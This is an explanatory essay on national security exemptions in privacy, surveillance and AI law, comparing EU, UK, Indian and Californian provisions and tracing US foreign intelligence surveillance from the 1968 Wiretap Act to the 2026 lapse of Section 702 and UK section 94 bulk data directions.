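# National security exemptions in technology law, and what their record predicts for AI rules

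## What a national security exemption is and how its wording decides its reach

A national security exemption is a provision that frees an activity, a body or a document from a legal duty, in whole or in part, on national security grounds. Laws on privacy, telecommunications and surveillance have long contained such provisions, and newer laws on artificial intelligence do too. Some fill a whole section of a statute, while one that matters for AI is only six words in a definition. Two laws can both be described as "exempting national security" yet exclude very different things.

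A company might sell the same frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, to consumers, a police force and an intelligence agency in the European Union. Consumers use it as an assistant, the police use it to search case files, and the intelligence agency uses it to sift intercepted messages. Different duties apply to each use, even though the model is the same.

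The consumer product falls under both the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its general law on personal data. The AI Act also covers the police force, but a separate directive governs the personal data it handles in criminal cases. The agency's use of the model falls outside the AI Act, and its intelligence work largely falls outside the GDPR. Under Recital 24, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that markets a system for both security and civilian purposes must still make it comply with the AI Act, though the agency remains free to use it for security work.

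California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, places its main duties on the developer. The law, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use. An intelligence agency is a third party, so the report appears to be due whoever the first buyer is. The report's contents, however, depend on a definition that contains an exemption.

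### Six ways to write one

The broadest form is the *scope exclusion*, which places an activity outside a law so that none of the law's duties apply. Article 2(2) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, excludes any handling of personal data for activities that EU law does not cover. The clause doesn't mention national security, but a recital, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, gives it as an example of such an activity.

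A *restriction clause* leaves the law in force but lets the state limit particular duties or rights if it can justify doing so. The GDPR also has one. Article 23 allows a legislature to restrict listed rights where this is "a necessary and proportionate measure in a democratic society" to safeguard national security, among other aims. The restricting law must specify, where relevant, details such as the categories of data, the safeguards against abuse and the storage periods. Because the list is closed, a state can use Article 23 to stop someone from seeing their file, but not to limit the duty to keep that file secure.

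Under section 27 of the UK's *Data Protection Act 2018*, a *ministerial certificate*, which is a certificate signed by a minister stating that national security requires an exemption, is "conclusive evidence of that fact". The UK government's *Data Protection Act 2018 National Security Certificates Guidance* explains that a body can rely on the exemption without a certificate, and that the purpose of getting one is greater legal certainty.

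Section 17(2)(a) of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, as published on India Code, lets the central government exempt data processing by any "instrumentality of the State" that it names in a notification, on grounds that include state security and public order. The executive therefore decides which bodies are exempt after Parliament has passed the law. The exemption also covers the central government's own processing of any data that a notified body gives it.

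The last two forms are both in California's SB 53, and both are easy to miss. A *definitional exemption* limits a law through the meaning of a key term. SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" does not include risk from "Lawful activity of the federal government", so every duty that relies on the term is narrower. A *redaction clause* permits someone to withhold parts of a required publication. SB 53 lets the developer redact what is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets or the national security of the United States, among other things. The developer must describe the character and justification of the redaction as far as the concern behind it permits, and keep the full text for five years.

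### Five questions that fix the reach of an exemption

The form tells a reader only roughly how much an exemption removes. Five questions do better:

1. Which activity or body does it cover?
2. Who decides that it applies?
3. Does a word such as "exclusively" or "necessary" limit it?
4. Can a court review the decision?
5. Does it expire?

The difference between an activity and a body decided the case of WK, as court papers call an Austrian undercover police investigator. In 2018 he testified before a parliamentary committee of inquiry into suspected political influence over the BVT, then Austria's office for protecting the constitution and countering terrorism. WK asked for anonymity, but parliament put the minutes on its website with his full name. When he complained under the GDPR, the president of the lower house and the Czech government argued that scrutiny of a security agency is itself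 a national security activity, and so outside the regulation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v WK* (2024). It read the exclusion strictly, as covering certain activities rather than certain people or institutions. Even an authority whose main job is national security must therefore follow the GDPR when it does something else, presumably including running its payroll. The court also found no sign that the committee had claimed the publication was necessary for national security under Article 23, the restriction clause, or had a law to support it, though it left the final check to the Austrian court. If the scope exclusion had applied, WK would have had no complaint under the GDPR, whereas the restriction clause required the committee to give a reason.

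India's section 17(2)(a), by contrast, exempts bodies, so once the government has notified an agency, its payroll appears to be exempt from the Act along with its surveillance.

The second question, who decides, has a different answer under nearly every form. A legislature decides under Article 23, a minister under the British Act, and the central government under the Indian one. Under California's redaction clause, a private company makes the first decision about what would endanger U.S. national security.

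The answer to the third question depends largely on limiting words. The AI Act's exclusion covers systems "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act still applies to dual-use products, which serve both civilian and security customers. The word "necessary" requires a link between the exemption and its aim that an outsider can test. India's phrase, "in the interests of", requires much less, because it is hard to think of an intelligence agency whose exemption would not be in the interests of state security on some reading.

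Of the laws compared here, India's also allows the least review. ELP's *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026), a law firm's paper, points out that people whose data a notified body handles have no right to notice, and that the Data Protection Board cannot hear their complaints. A challenge to the notification itself would have to go to the ordinary courts. The paper also finds nothing in the Act that requires a notification to include safeguards or an end date.

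The security clause's missing end date looks deliberate, because the drafters included time limits elsewhere in the same Act. Section 17(5) lets the government exempt classes of organisation from any provision, but only during the Act's first five years and only for a stated period. A sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, would at least force ministers to argue for the security exemption again.

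### Why governments want exemptions, and the standard objection

Some of the reasons for national security exemptions are good. The most obvious is secrecy, since a duty to tell people that an agency holds their data would also warn suspects, and another is speed. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights describes a British tribunal's concerns about applying EU data retention safeguards to security work. The tribunal thought that requiring prior authorisation (approval by a judge or other independent body before an agency uses a power) could undermine the agencies' ability to tackle threats, and that giving notice would be impractical and dangerous.

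Another argument for exemptions is that command should stay with the minister or commander who answers for an operation. A civilian regulator who could switch off a system during an operation would share that command without answering for the result.

Another reason for an exemption is that other law may already apply. The AI Act's preamble gives this reason for excluding military systems, stating that public international law is the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. It justifies the national security exclusion by the responsibility of the member states, the operational needs of the work, and any national rules that apply to it. The argument from the law of armed conflict therefore does not apply to an intelligence agency reading messages in peacetime. Even on the battlefield, that law mostly concerns whom a force may attack and by what means. It has no obvious counterpart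 to a rule requiring developers to test a model for loss of control and report the results.

These reasons seem to support narrower exemptions than governments often get. Secrecy is a reason to withhold a test result from the public, but hardly a reason to skip the test. The need for speed is a reason not to require approval in advance, but it gives little reason to rule out inspection, complaints or litigation after an agency has used a power. The command argument is about who can halt an operation, and most duties on developers apply long before an operation begins.

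Critics usually object instead that the party that benefits from the exemption also decides what "national security" means. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, notes that EU member states share no common definition, and reports that civil society groups fear governments will stretch the term to fields such as border management. The Court of Justice has offered a definition based on the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. But Vogiatzoglou shows that EU law defines "public security" in much the same words, and EU law does regulate public security. The Court tries to separate the two by how serious and specific the threat is, but this is little help to a company that must decide which rules its product has to meet before selling it.

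Somebody has to decide, and the government has the facts, which justifies letting it decide first. Whether anyone may check the decision afterwards is a separate question. The objection is much stronger against India's notifications than against a GDPR exclusion that judges read strictly.

### Deference, standing, secrets and proportionality

Whether a check afterwards amounts to anything depends on a handful of legal ideas that recur across countries.

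*Judicial deference* is a court's practice of giving weight to the executive's judgment instead of deciding the matter afresh. Judges often defer out of habit, because they think ministers know more about threats, but a statute can also require it. Under the British Act, a tribunal that disagrees with a minister's decision to issue a certificate may quash it only if, applying the principles of judicial review, it finds that the minister lacked reasonable grounds for issuing it.

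*Standing* is the question of who may sue. US federal courts require a concrete injury that the plaintiff can trace to the defendant and that a ruling could remedy. The British Act gives the main appeal against a certificate to a person "directly affected" by it. Either is hard to show when a programme is secret, because people seldom learn that an agency has their data. Standing may well be even harder to show for frontier AI. Privacy law gives individuals rights, but if a developer fails to report an incident with a model on a classified network, it is unclear which individual has been injured.

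Even a plaintiff with standing can be denied evidence, because the American *state secrets privilege* lets the government block disclosure that would harm national security. The Cato Institute article *State Secrets Sidestep* describes two versions of the privilege. One, from the nineteenth-century case *Totten*, stops a court from hearing certain disputes at all. The other, from *Reynolds* in 1953, removes particular evidence from a case that may otherwise continue. The head of the responsible department must formally claim the privilege. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine*, the privilege belongs only to the government, which may step into a lawsuit between other parties to assert it. The government could do this in a suit against an AI company over its work for an intelligence agency. The Congressional Research Service's *The State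 Secrets Privilege* already lists government contracts and employment disputes among the areas where the privilege arises.

Courts have not settled how closely judges should examine such a claim. Abu Zubaydah, a detainee whom the CIA had held in secret, wanted evidence about a CIA site in Poland for use in proceedings there, and an appeals court held that the privilege did not cover information that was already public. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in 2022, holding that the privilege did apply to information that could confirm or deny the site's existence. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, and MTSU's *United States v. Zubaydah* describes his worry that such deference came close to the old principle that the king can do no wrong. The Cato article objects that the ruling left lower courts with no workable guidance.

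In the EU, the argument usually starts from Article 4(2) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, under which "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". In WK's case, the Court of Justice accepted that states define their own essential security interests, but held that a national security purpose cannot by itself make EU law inapplicable. Governments tend to read the sentence more broadly, as keeping EU law out of national security altogether.

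The European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty that also binds countries outside the EU, has no such sentence, and Vogiatzoglou stresses that it does not exclude national security from its scope. Article 8, which protects private life and correspondence, treats security as one of the aims for which a state may interfere with the right. The interference must have a basis in law and be "necessary in a democratic society". In practice, judges look for a pressing need and for proportionality, meaning that the gain is worth the intrusion and no milder measure would have worked. Feeding intercepted messages into a model plainly interferes with the right, but a developer's failure to publish a safety framework does not, or not obviously, so the most demanding test in European law may have little application to frontier safety duties.

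### When a duty has hollowed out

A duty has been *hollowed out* when it stays in the statute but no longer applies to the uses it was most needed for. Critics could apply the term to any exemption they dislike, so it needs criteria that can show when a law has not been hollowed out.

Judging whether an exemption defeats a duty's purpose requires first identifying that purpose, preferably from the legislature's own words. The findings in SB 53, for instance, name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. An exemption defeats the purpose if it removes the uses where those dangers are greatest, not just some marginal uses, and no adequate parallel regime covers them. A parallel regime is a separate set of rules, usually from the executive, for activities that the general law leaves out. It is adequate if it imposes a comparable duty and someone outside the agency that runs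 the system can check compliance.

Broad wording alone does not meet these conditions. India's section 17(2)(a) makes hollowing out easy, but whether it happens depends on which agencies the government exempts by notification and what rules those agencies follow instead. If a court or an inspector enforces the duty against a security agency over its objection, that is good evidence that the duty has not hollowed out. In the example of the company with three buyers, if the developer tests the version it sells to the intelligence agency and shows the results only to an inspector with a security clearance, the public can no longer see the results, but the duty to test still binds. The duty has hollowed out if nobody tests that version, or if nobody outside the agency can find out whether anyone did, even if the consumer version fully complies.

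## US foreign intelligence surveillance, from the 1968 wiretap law to the lapse of Section 702

The US exemption for foreign intelligence began as a broad disclaimer in the 1968 wiretap law. Congress later narrowed it to a definition and created a special court for this surveillance, then expanded the exemption again through Section 702. Section 702 expired in June 2026, but the surveillance it authorised continues.

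The Wiretap Act of 1968 required police to get a judge's warrant before listening to phone calls. Congress included a disclaimer, at section 2511(3) of title 18 of the US Code, that nothing in the Act limited the president's constitutional power to take such measures "as he deems necessary" to protect the country from foreign attack, to obtain essential foreign intelligence, or to prevent the overthrow of the government by force. The clause named no agency, set no end date and let the president decide what was necessary. It didn't grant him any power to wiretap, but it preserved any constitutional power he might have to do so.

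### *Keith* and the question it left open

The Nixon administration treated the clause as something closer to permission to wiretap without a warrant. Federal prosecutors had charged three men with conspiring to destroy government property, and one of them with bombing a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Agents had overheard that man on a wiretap approved by the attorney general but not by a judge. When Judge Damon Keith ordered the prosecutors to disclose the conversations to the defence, the government asked higher courts to overrule him. The case became *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), known as *Keith* after the judge.

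The Supreme Court ruled against the government without a dissent. It held that Congress, in the 1968 clause, "simply left presidential powers where it found them", so the case depended on the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The Court held that the amendment requires a judge's prior approval even when the government wiretaps people it considers a domestic security threat. The government had argued that such threats were too subtle for judges to assess and that telling judges about them would risk leaks. The Court replied that if senior officials could not explain a threat to a judge, one might doubt whether they had probable cause.

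*Keith* covered only domestic threats, though. The justices expressly declined to decide whether the president needed a warrant to spy on foreign powers and their agents inside the United States, and some lower courts accepted that he did not. After 1972, the disclaimer left the president very little room for warrantless surveillance of domestic threats, but possibly a great deal for surveillance of foreign powers and their agents.

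### Congress builds a court

The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry that Senator Frank Church chaired in 1975 and 1976, showed how the executive had used its discretion. It found that officials had consistently spied on people in the United States without warrants because of their political views, not because of any genuine security concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

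Congress answered with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. It repealed the disclaimer, created a separate regime for intelligence surveillance, and made FISA and the criminal wiretap law the "exclusive means" of conducting electronic surveillance. To tap the phone of a suspected spy in New York, the government now had to show a new Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent and was using that phone. The court sits in secret and normally hears only the government, which is a large concession to the agencies, but its approval comes before the surveillance and from outside the executive.

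FISA's definitions preserved part of the old exemption. The law's "electronic surveillance" mostly means interception inside the United States or aimed at people there, so the National Security Agency (NSA) could keep tapping foreign cables abroad under presidential orders alone. A second exception applies inside the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general can approve up to a year of surveillance without a court order if it is aimed solely at channels that only foreign powers use, or at technical signals from property that they openly control. The attorney general must certify under oath that the surveillance is unlikely to pick up Americans' communications.

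The second exception is narrow. The first mattered more as technology changed, because by the 2000s many emails between foreigners were stored on servers in California. The NSA now needed a court order to monitor a target it could have monitored freely on a foreign cable, only because of the email company the target used. This was a fair complaint about the 1978 law, and it became the main argument for Section 702.

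### Around the court, then through it

After the attacks of September 2001, the George W. Bush administration bypassed the FISA court and began collecting communications with one end abroad when it reasonably believed that one party had links to a terrorist organisation. Officials considered FISA's procedures too burdensome and claimed authority chiefly from the president's constitutional powers and Congress's authorisation of force against al-Qaeda. In substance, this revived the 1968 disclaimer, which Congress had repealed 23 years earlier.

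The programme became public in 2005, and the administration then asked the surveillance court to approve it. In January 2007 the court approved an order that let the government decide whether it had probable cause to link someone to al-Qaeda. When the order came up for renewal in May, the court resumed making that decision, so the government had to seek approval for each target. The administration told Congress that this took considerable resources and created an "intelligence gap".

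The stricter rule lasted about three months, until Congress passed the Protect America Act in August 2007. This temporary law let the attorney general authorise a year of collection against people abroad, and the court checked only whether the government's procedures were clearly wrong. It expired in February 2008. That July, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which added Section 702 and shielded phone companies from lawsuits over their help with the earlier programme.

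Meanwhile the government had gained a larger power by persuading the surveillance court to read the word "relevant" broadly. Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001, as Congress amended it in 2006, let the FBI obtain business records if it had reasonable grounds to believe they were "relevant" to an authorised investigation into terrorism or spying. In 2006 the court accepted that the records of nearly all Americans' phone calls were relevant, on the theory that unknown plotters' calls must be somewhere among them. The records covered the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what was said. The public learned of the collection in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked an order to the phone company Verizon.

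The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a Verizon customer, so the leaked order gave it proof, which earlier plaintiffs had lacked, that the government was collecting its records. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court in New York held that the programme went beyond the statute and called the government's concept of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". The court did not rule on whether the programme was constitutional, and it did not order an immediate halt because Section 215 was weeks from expiring. In June 2015, Congress ended the bulk programme with a law that required the government to request records by a specific term, such as a phone number. Section 215 lapsed in 2020.

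The word "relevant" probably failed as a limit partly because the surveillance court heard only from the government when interpreting it. But the trial judge in the ACLU's case heard both sides and still ruled for the government. The leak seems to have mattered more than whether a court heard both sides. Without it, no second court would have considered the practice, which most of the public had never heard of, and Congress would not have voted on it.

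### How Section 702 works

Section 702 dropped the individual court order for foreigners abroad. The steps below still govern the collection that continues today.

Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the surveillance court a certification. It contains rules for choosing targets, limiting what agencies keep and share about Americans, and searching the collected data. The court checks the rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment and can order changes. If it approves them, collection can run for up to a year without the judges approving individual targets.

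Analysts choose the targets themselves. A target must be a non-US person whom they reasonably believe to be abroad, and the purpose must be to acquire foreign intelligence. Foreign intelligence includes information about "the conduct of the foreign affairs of the United States" and, since 2024, about the international trade in drugs causing overdose deaths. Nobody has to suspect the target of a crime or of working for a foreign government. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the news site anoni.net (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

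The government then sends communications companies directives ordering them to help. Some companies hand over a target's messages from their own servers. Others run the internet's main cables and help the NSA pick messages out of the passing traffic, which is known as "upstream" collection. A company can contest a directive before the surveillance court, and the government can ask the same court to enforce it. The court can hold a company in contempt if it still refuses to comply.

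Suppose the NSA targets an engineer in Ankara for what she may know about a missile programme. It also collects her emails to an old classmate in Ohio. This is called *incidental collection*, and it is a predictable result of the surveillance's design, since people abroad often write to Americans. Months later, an FBI agent with a question about the classmate searches the database for his name and reads the emails. The agent would have needed a court order to wiretap the classmate directly, but the search generally requires approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer and a written statement of the facts that justify it. A search for a politician or a journalist requires the approval of the FBI's deputy director.

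Supporters and critics emphasise different stages of the programme, and both of their accounts can be true. Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, stresses in a fact sheet that the programme captures an American's information only when a foreign target talks to or about that American. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, stresses that agencies later search the data specifically to find Americans' calls and emails. It says the searches have covered people including protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The limits on targeting apply when the NSA collects a message, but they do little to protect the classmate in Ohio once the message is in the database.

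The government defends the programme as useful, saying that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). That is good evidence that the collection is valuable, but it doesn't measure the value of searching the collection for information about Americans without a warrant, which is what most of the fight in Congress is about.

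### Why most challenges failed

Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued over Section 702 on the day it became law. They regularly spoke to people abroad whom the NSA might well target, and some had begun travelling to meet sources in person instead of calling them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the plaintiffs lacked standing. A future injury had to be "certainly impending", and theirs would occur only if the government targeted their contacts, used Section 702 to do so, got the surveillance court's approval, succeeded in collecting the communications, and picked up the plaintiffs' own conversations. The travel costs didn't count, because the plaintiffs had chosen to incur them out of a fear the Court considered speculative.

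The majority denied that this prevented courts from reviewing Section 702. It reasoned that prosecutors who used the resulting evidence would have to notify the defendant, who could then challenge the law. But the Justice Department did not start giving defendants that notice until later in 2013.

Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, argued that it had standing because its users' communications were so numerous and widespread that the NSA could hardly run upstream collection without copying some of them. In *Wikimedia v. NSA* (2021), a divided appeals court accepted that this was enough to raise a genuine dispute about standing, the issue on which Amnesty had lost. It still dismissed the case under the state secrets privilege, because the government could not defend itself without revealing such secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2023.

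FISA appears to offer a way round that problem. If the attorney general swears that disclosure would harm national security, a judge can examine the surveillance material in private and decide whether the surveillance was lawful. Three Muslim men in southern California, who alleged that the FBI had sent an informant into their mosques because of their religion, argued that Congress meant this procedure to replace the state secrets privilege. An appeals court agreed, but in *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022) the Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that FISA did not displace the privilege. The justices didn't decide whether the privilege required dismissal of the men's claims, but their ruling closed the most promising route for civil plaintiffs to have a secret programme reviewed by an ordinary judge.

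The Justice Department's change of policy on notice led to the most important ruling so far. Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident living in Brooklyn, had already pleaded guilty to a terrorism charge when prosecutors told him that some of their evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. He withdrew the plea and challenged the evidence. In 2019 the federal appeals court in New York upheld the incidental collection of his messages, but held that a later search of the database is a separate Fourth Amendment event and must itself be reasonable. It sent the case back to the trial court to determine what searches the government had made.

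In a ruling released in early 2025, the trial judge held that the government must presumptively get a warrant before searching Section 702 data for a US person, and that an exception for foreign intelligence didn't apply. She still denied Hasbajrami's motion to suppress the evidence, because the agents had reasonably believed they were acting lawfully. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this was the first court to require a warrant for such searches, and in March 2026 the case was before the same appeals court for a second time.

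The ruling may not survive. *Section 702*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, and notes that the surveillance court has held four times that an FBI search is not a separate Fourth Amendment event. It compares such a search to an investigator looking up a suspect's tax returns, which the government also already has. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because US tax law generally requires a court order before the FBI can see someone's returns in a non-tax criminal case. Christopher Wray, a former FBI director, made the better practical argument that agents usually run these searches early in an investigation, before they could show probable cause. A warrant rule would therefore prevent many searches, not just delay them. Critics would reply that a warrant rule is meant to prevent searches made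 without probable cause.

The ACLU and Hasbajrami got rulings on whether the surveillance was legal, while Amnesty and Wikimedia did not. The evidence each had explains this better than the strength of their legal arguments. The ACLU had a leaked order and Hasbajrami had a notice from prosecutors, so both could show that the surveillance had affected them without the government disclosing secrets.

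### A wider definition of "provider"

Congress last renewed Section 702 in April 2024, through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The Act narrowed some powers, for example by permanently banning the collection of messages that merely mention a target and barring most FBI searches done solely to find evidence of a crime. But it also widened the set of companies that the government can compel to help.

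The government can issue a directive only to an "electronic communication service provider". The old definition covered phone companies, email and messaging services, firms that offer the public computer storage or processing, and other communication providers with access to messages. In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that one company did not meet this definition, and the court of review agreed in 2023. The published opinions hide the company's identity, but The New York Times reported that the dispute was about a data centre.

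The 2024 Act extended the duty to assist with surveillance to any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. It excluded dwellings, community facilities, places of public accommodation such as hotels, and places that serve food. Congress apparently thought the wording could otherwise cover even restaurants. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told Congress that the change lets the government compel help from "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations. The Justice Department promised senators in 2024 that it would use the new wording only for the type of provider in the court dispute. That promise does not have the force of a statute, so a later attorney general could drop it.

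The amendment clearly covers data centres, because their operators have access to equipment that stores and transmits communications. Data centres also appear to be the reason for the amendment.

It is less clear how the definition applies to AI companies, and no published ruling seems to address the question. The older definition probably already covered a company that runs an online chatbot, because such a company offers the public computer processing and often stores what users type. If it did not, the new wording probably does. The same goes for a cloud company that hosts someone else's model. This reasoning does not extend to a developer that only publishes a model's weights for download, because the developer has no access to the equipment on which others run the model.

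US law defines an electronic communication broadly enough to include most transfers of data, so a conversation between a user in Berlin and an American chatbot would plausibly count. The NSA could then target the user and direct the company to hand over the conversation. But a directive compels only the help needed to acquire communications, and nothing in Section 702 appears to let the government tell a company how to train, test or modify a model. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow the definition again and require warrants for searches.

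### Expiry without an end to collection

The 2024 Act set Section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress passed short extensions that moved the date to 12 June, but by then the dispute over warrants had widened to include personnel. Democratic support for renewal collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A final House vote on an extension failed on 11 June. The law lapsed the next night for the first time since 2008, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted.

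Collection continued because Congress had provided for a lapse. Under the transition rules of the 2008 law, any "order, authorization, or directive" in force when the statute ends remains in force until its own expiry date. The surveillance court had approved a new one-year certification on 17 March, about five weeks before the original deadline. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Companies also keep their legal protection for helping, and the court can still enforce directives against them.

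News From The States reported that Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, warned of "high-stakes litigation" and a real possibility that some collection would stop. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, said in WNYC's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk when Congress could have reduced it to zero.

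Precedent favours keeping existing directives in force after the law lapses. When the Protect America Act expired in 2008, the government was trying to force a company, later identified in declassified papers as Yahoo, to obey a directive issued before the expiry. The surveillance court held that transition language similar to Section 702's preserved both the directive and the court's own jurisdiction. The court of review affirmed without discussing jurisdiction. As of early December 2026, no company was publicly known to have won a challenge to a directive on the ground that Section 702 had lapsed.

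Critics of the programme seldom mention that all of FISA's Title VII expired, including the sections that required the government to get an individual court order to target Americans abroad. Existing orders under those sections also remain in effect, but the statutory requirement to get new ones has lapsed.

The court opinion that allows the programme to continue is secret. WIRED reported some of its contents, which VPNLab.io relays in *Senators* (2026). According to that account, the court objected to search filters that let analysts pull Americans' messages out of the collected data without the approvals, written justifications or records that the law requires. It still approved another year of surveillance. Because the opinion is unpublished, nobody outside government can tell how serious the violations were or what the court ordered the agencies to do about them.

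In April the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate intelligence committee asked the government to publish the opinion within 15 days. The deadline for releasing it, 180 days after the court issued it, passed on 13 September. In October Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law and asked it to name the officials responsible. The advocacy group EPIC sued for the opinion on 24 November. The case is a small but clear test of whether a duty that remains in the statute still works in practice. The duty to publish is meant to let Congress and the public judge the programme before they renew it, so it will have failed if the opinion appears only after Congress has voted.

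That vote may come soon. In a joint letter in November, the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to bring Section 702 back, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach Section 702 to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, before the new Congress takes office in January. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, but Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Himes, a Democratic supporter of the programme who is in line to chair the House intelligence committee, wants a vote now because "it's going to be a very different 702" if the new Congress writes it.

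More than 25 civil society groups objected on 12 November that adding the extension so late would deny Congress a proper debate. Wyden said in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that he had never felt so close to real reform. As of 18 November, House and Senate negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include Section 702, and that was still the latest position given in an account from 4 December.

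If Congress passes nothing by 17 March, the government will generally have to ask the surveillance court for a separate order for each target and show probable cause. That is not feasible for about 350,000 targets, many of whom would not qualify, because they are not agents of a foreign power. Officials could move some of the work to collection abroad, where FISA has never required a court order to target foreigners.

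On 6 June two senior Republican senators, Grassley and Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to urge Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft, "if necessary", an executive order to fill the gap left by Section 702. Such an order could probably authorise more collection overseas. Inside the United States, it would conflict with the "exclusive means" clause of 1978, which did not expire with Section 702. To override that clause, the president would have to claim, as Bush did after 2001, that the Constitution lets him gather foreign intelligence regardless of the statute. The Supreme Court left open in *Keith* whether he may do so without a warrant, and it has still not decided the question.

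## British telecoms directions and data protection certificates

Section 94 of Britain's Telecommunications Act 1984 was worded almost as openly as the American disclaimer of 1968, but unlike the disclaimer, it granted a power. A minister could give a telecoms operator whatever directions "of a general character" seemed "requisite or expedient" in the interests of national security or of relations with a foreign government. The operator had to obey, whatever its other duties under the Act. Ministers had to show each direction to Parliament unless they thought disclosure would harm those same interests, and they could order the operator to keep it secret.

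The clause had no end date and didn't mention communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when, where and how, but not what they said. Ministers still used the clause from 1998 to collect this data in bulk, and the public found out in 2015.

### A clause written for landlines

In 1984 Britain's only commercial phone service ran over landlines. The first commercial mobile call was made in January 1985, and dial-up internet arrived in 1992. An agency that wanted communications data in 1984 could at best get billing records and the names behind unlisted numbers. Twenty years later, section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 also covered the location of mobile phones and records of internet use.

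GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, obtained its first bulk data directions in 1998 and more from 2001. MI5, the domestic security service, followed in 2005. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2016) records that the agencies agreed that most people in the data were unlikely to interest them. GCHQ merged the records with its intercepted material and said that about 5% of its original intelligence reports drew wholly or partly on them.

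Parliament changed the surrounding law twice in those years, and both times the government kept quiet about the practice. In 2000 Parliament wrote detailed rules for obtaining communications data, but included a saving clause that left other powers intact. In 2003 it replaced "requisite or expedient" with "necessary" and required each direction to be proportionate. This tightened the law on paper, though few of those voting can have known how the power was being used.

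The agencies also held bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of information, such as passport or financial records, mostly about people of no intelligence interest. In an internal policy of 2010, MI5 rated its bulk financial data a "HIGH corporate risk" because the public did not expect it to have such data. The government acknowledged the datasets in March 2015 and the section 94 collection that November, alongside a draft bill to replace the old powers.

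### What the tribunal held in 2016 and 2018

Privacy International, a London advocacy group, challenged both practices in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies. The tribunal can read secret evidence in closed hearings and have its own counsel test it. It can also decide legal questions on assumed facts, so a claimant doesn't have to prove that an agency collected their data. Amnesty lost in the US Supreme Court because it lacked that kind of proof.

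In October 2016 the tribunal ruled partly for each side. Privacy International had argued that section 94, an old and vague power, could not be used to bypass the detailed rules of 2000. The tribunal disagreed, because section 94 was clear enough and the saving clause had preserved it. It therefore held that the collection had always been lawful in domestic law.

The collection breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights until November 2015, because nobody outside government could have foreseen it from the published law and independent oversight was inadequate. The tribunal held that the collection met the Convention's standard from then on, since the government had admitted it, published handling rules and improved supervision. It did not require a judge to approve directions in advance.

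The 2018 judgment concerned who had chosen the data, a decision that section 94 gave to the minister personally. A GCHQ witness first said that the Foreign Secretary had always decided the categories and that officials' role in requesting them was "a purely formal one". The tribunal asked for details, and a month later the witness made substantial corrections. He then faced cross-examination in open court.

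The files showed that many directions covered every communication on a company's network and told the company to supply data "if requested to do so by GCHQ". GCHQ then requested the data it wanted, sometimes by letter and sometimes apparently only orally. A company that received an oral request could not check it against what the minister had approved. In *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2018), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal called such a direction "in form" a "carte blanche" and held that most of the directions at issue from 2001 to 2012 were unlawful.

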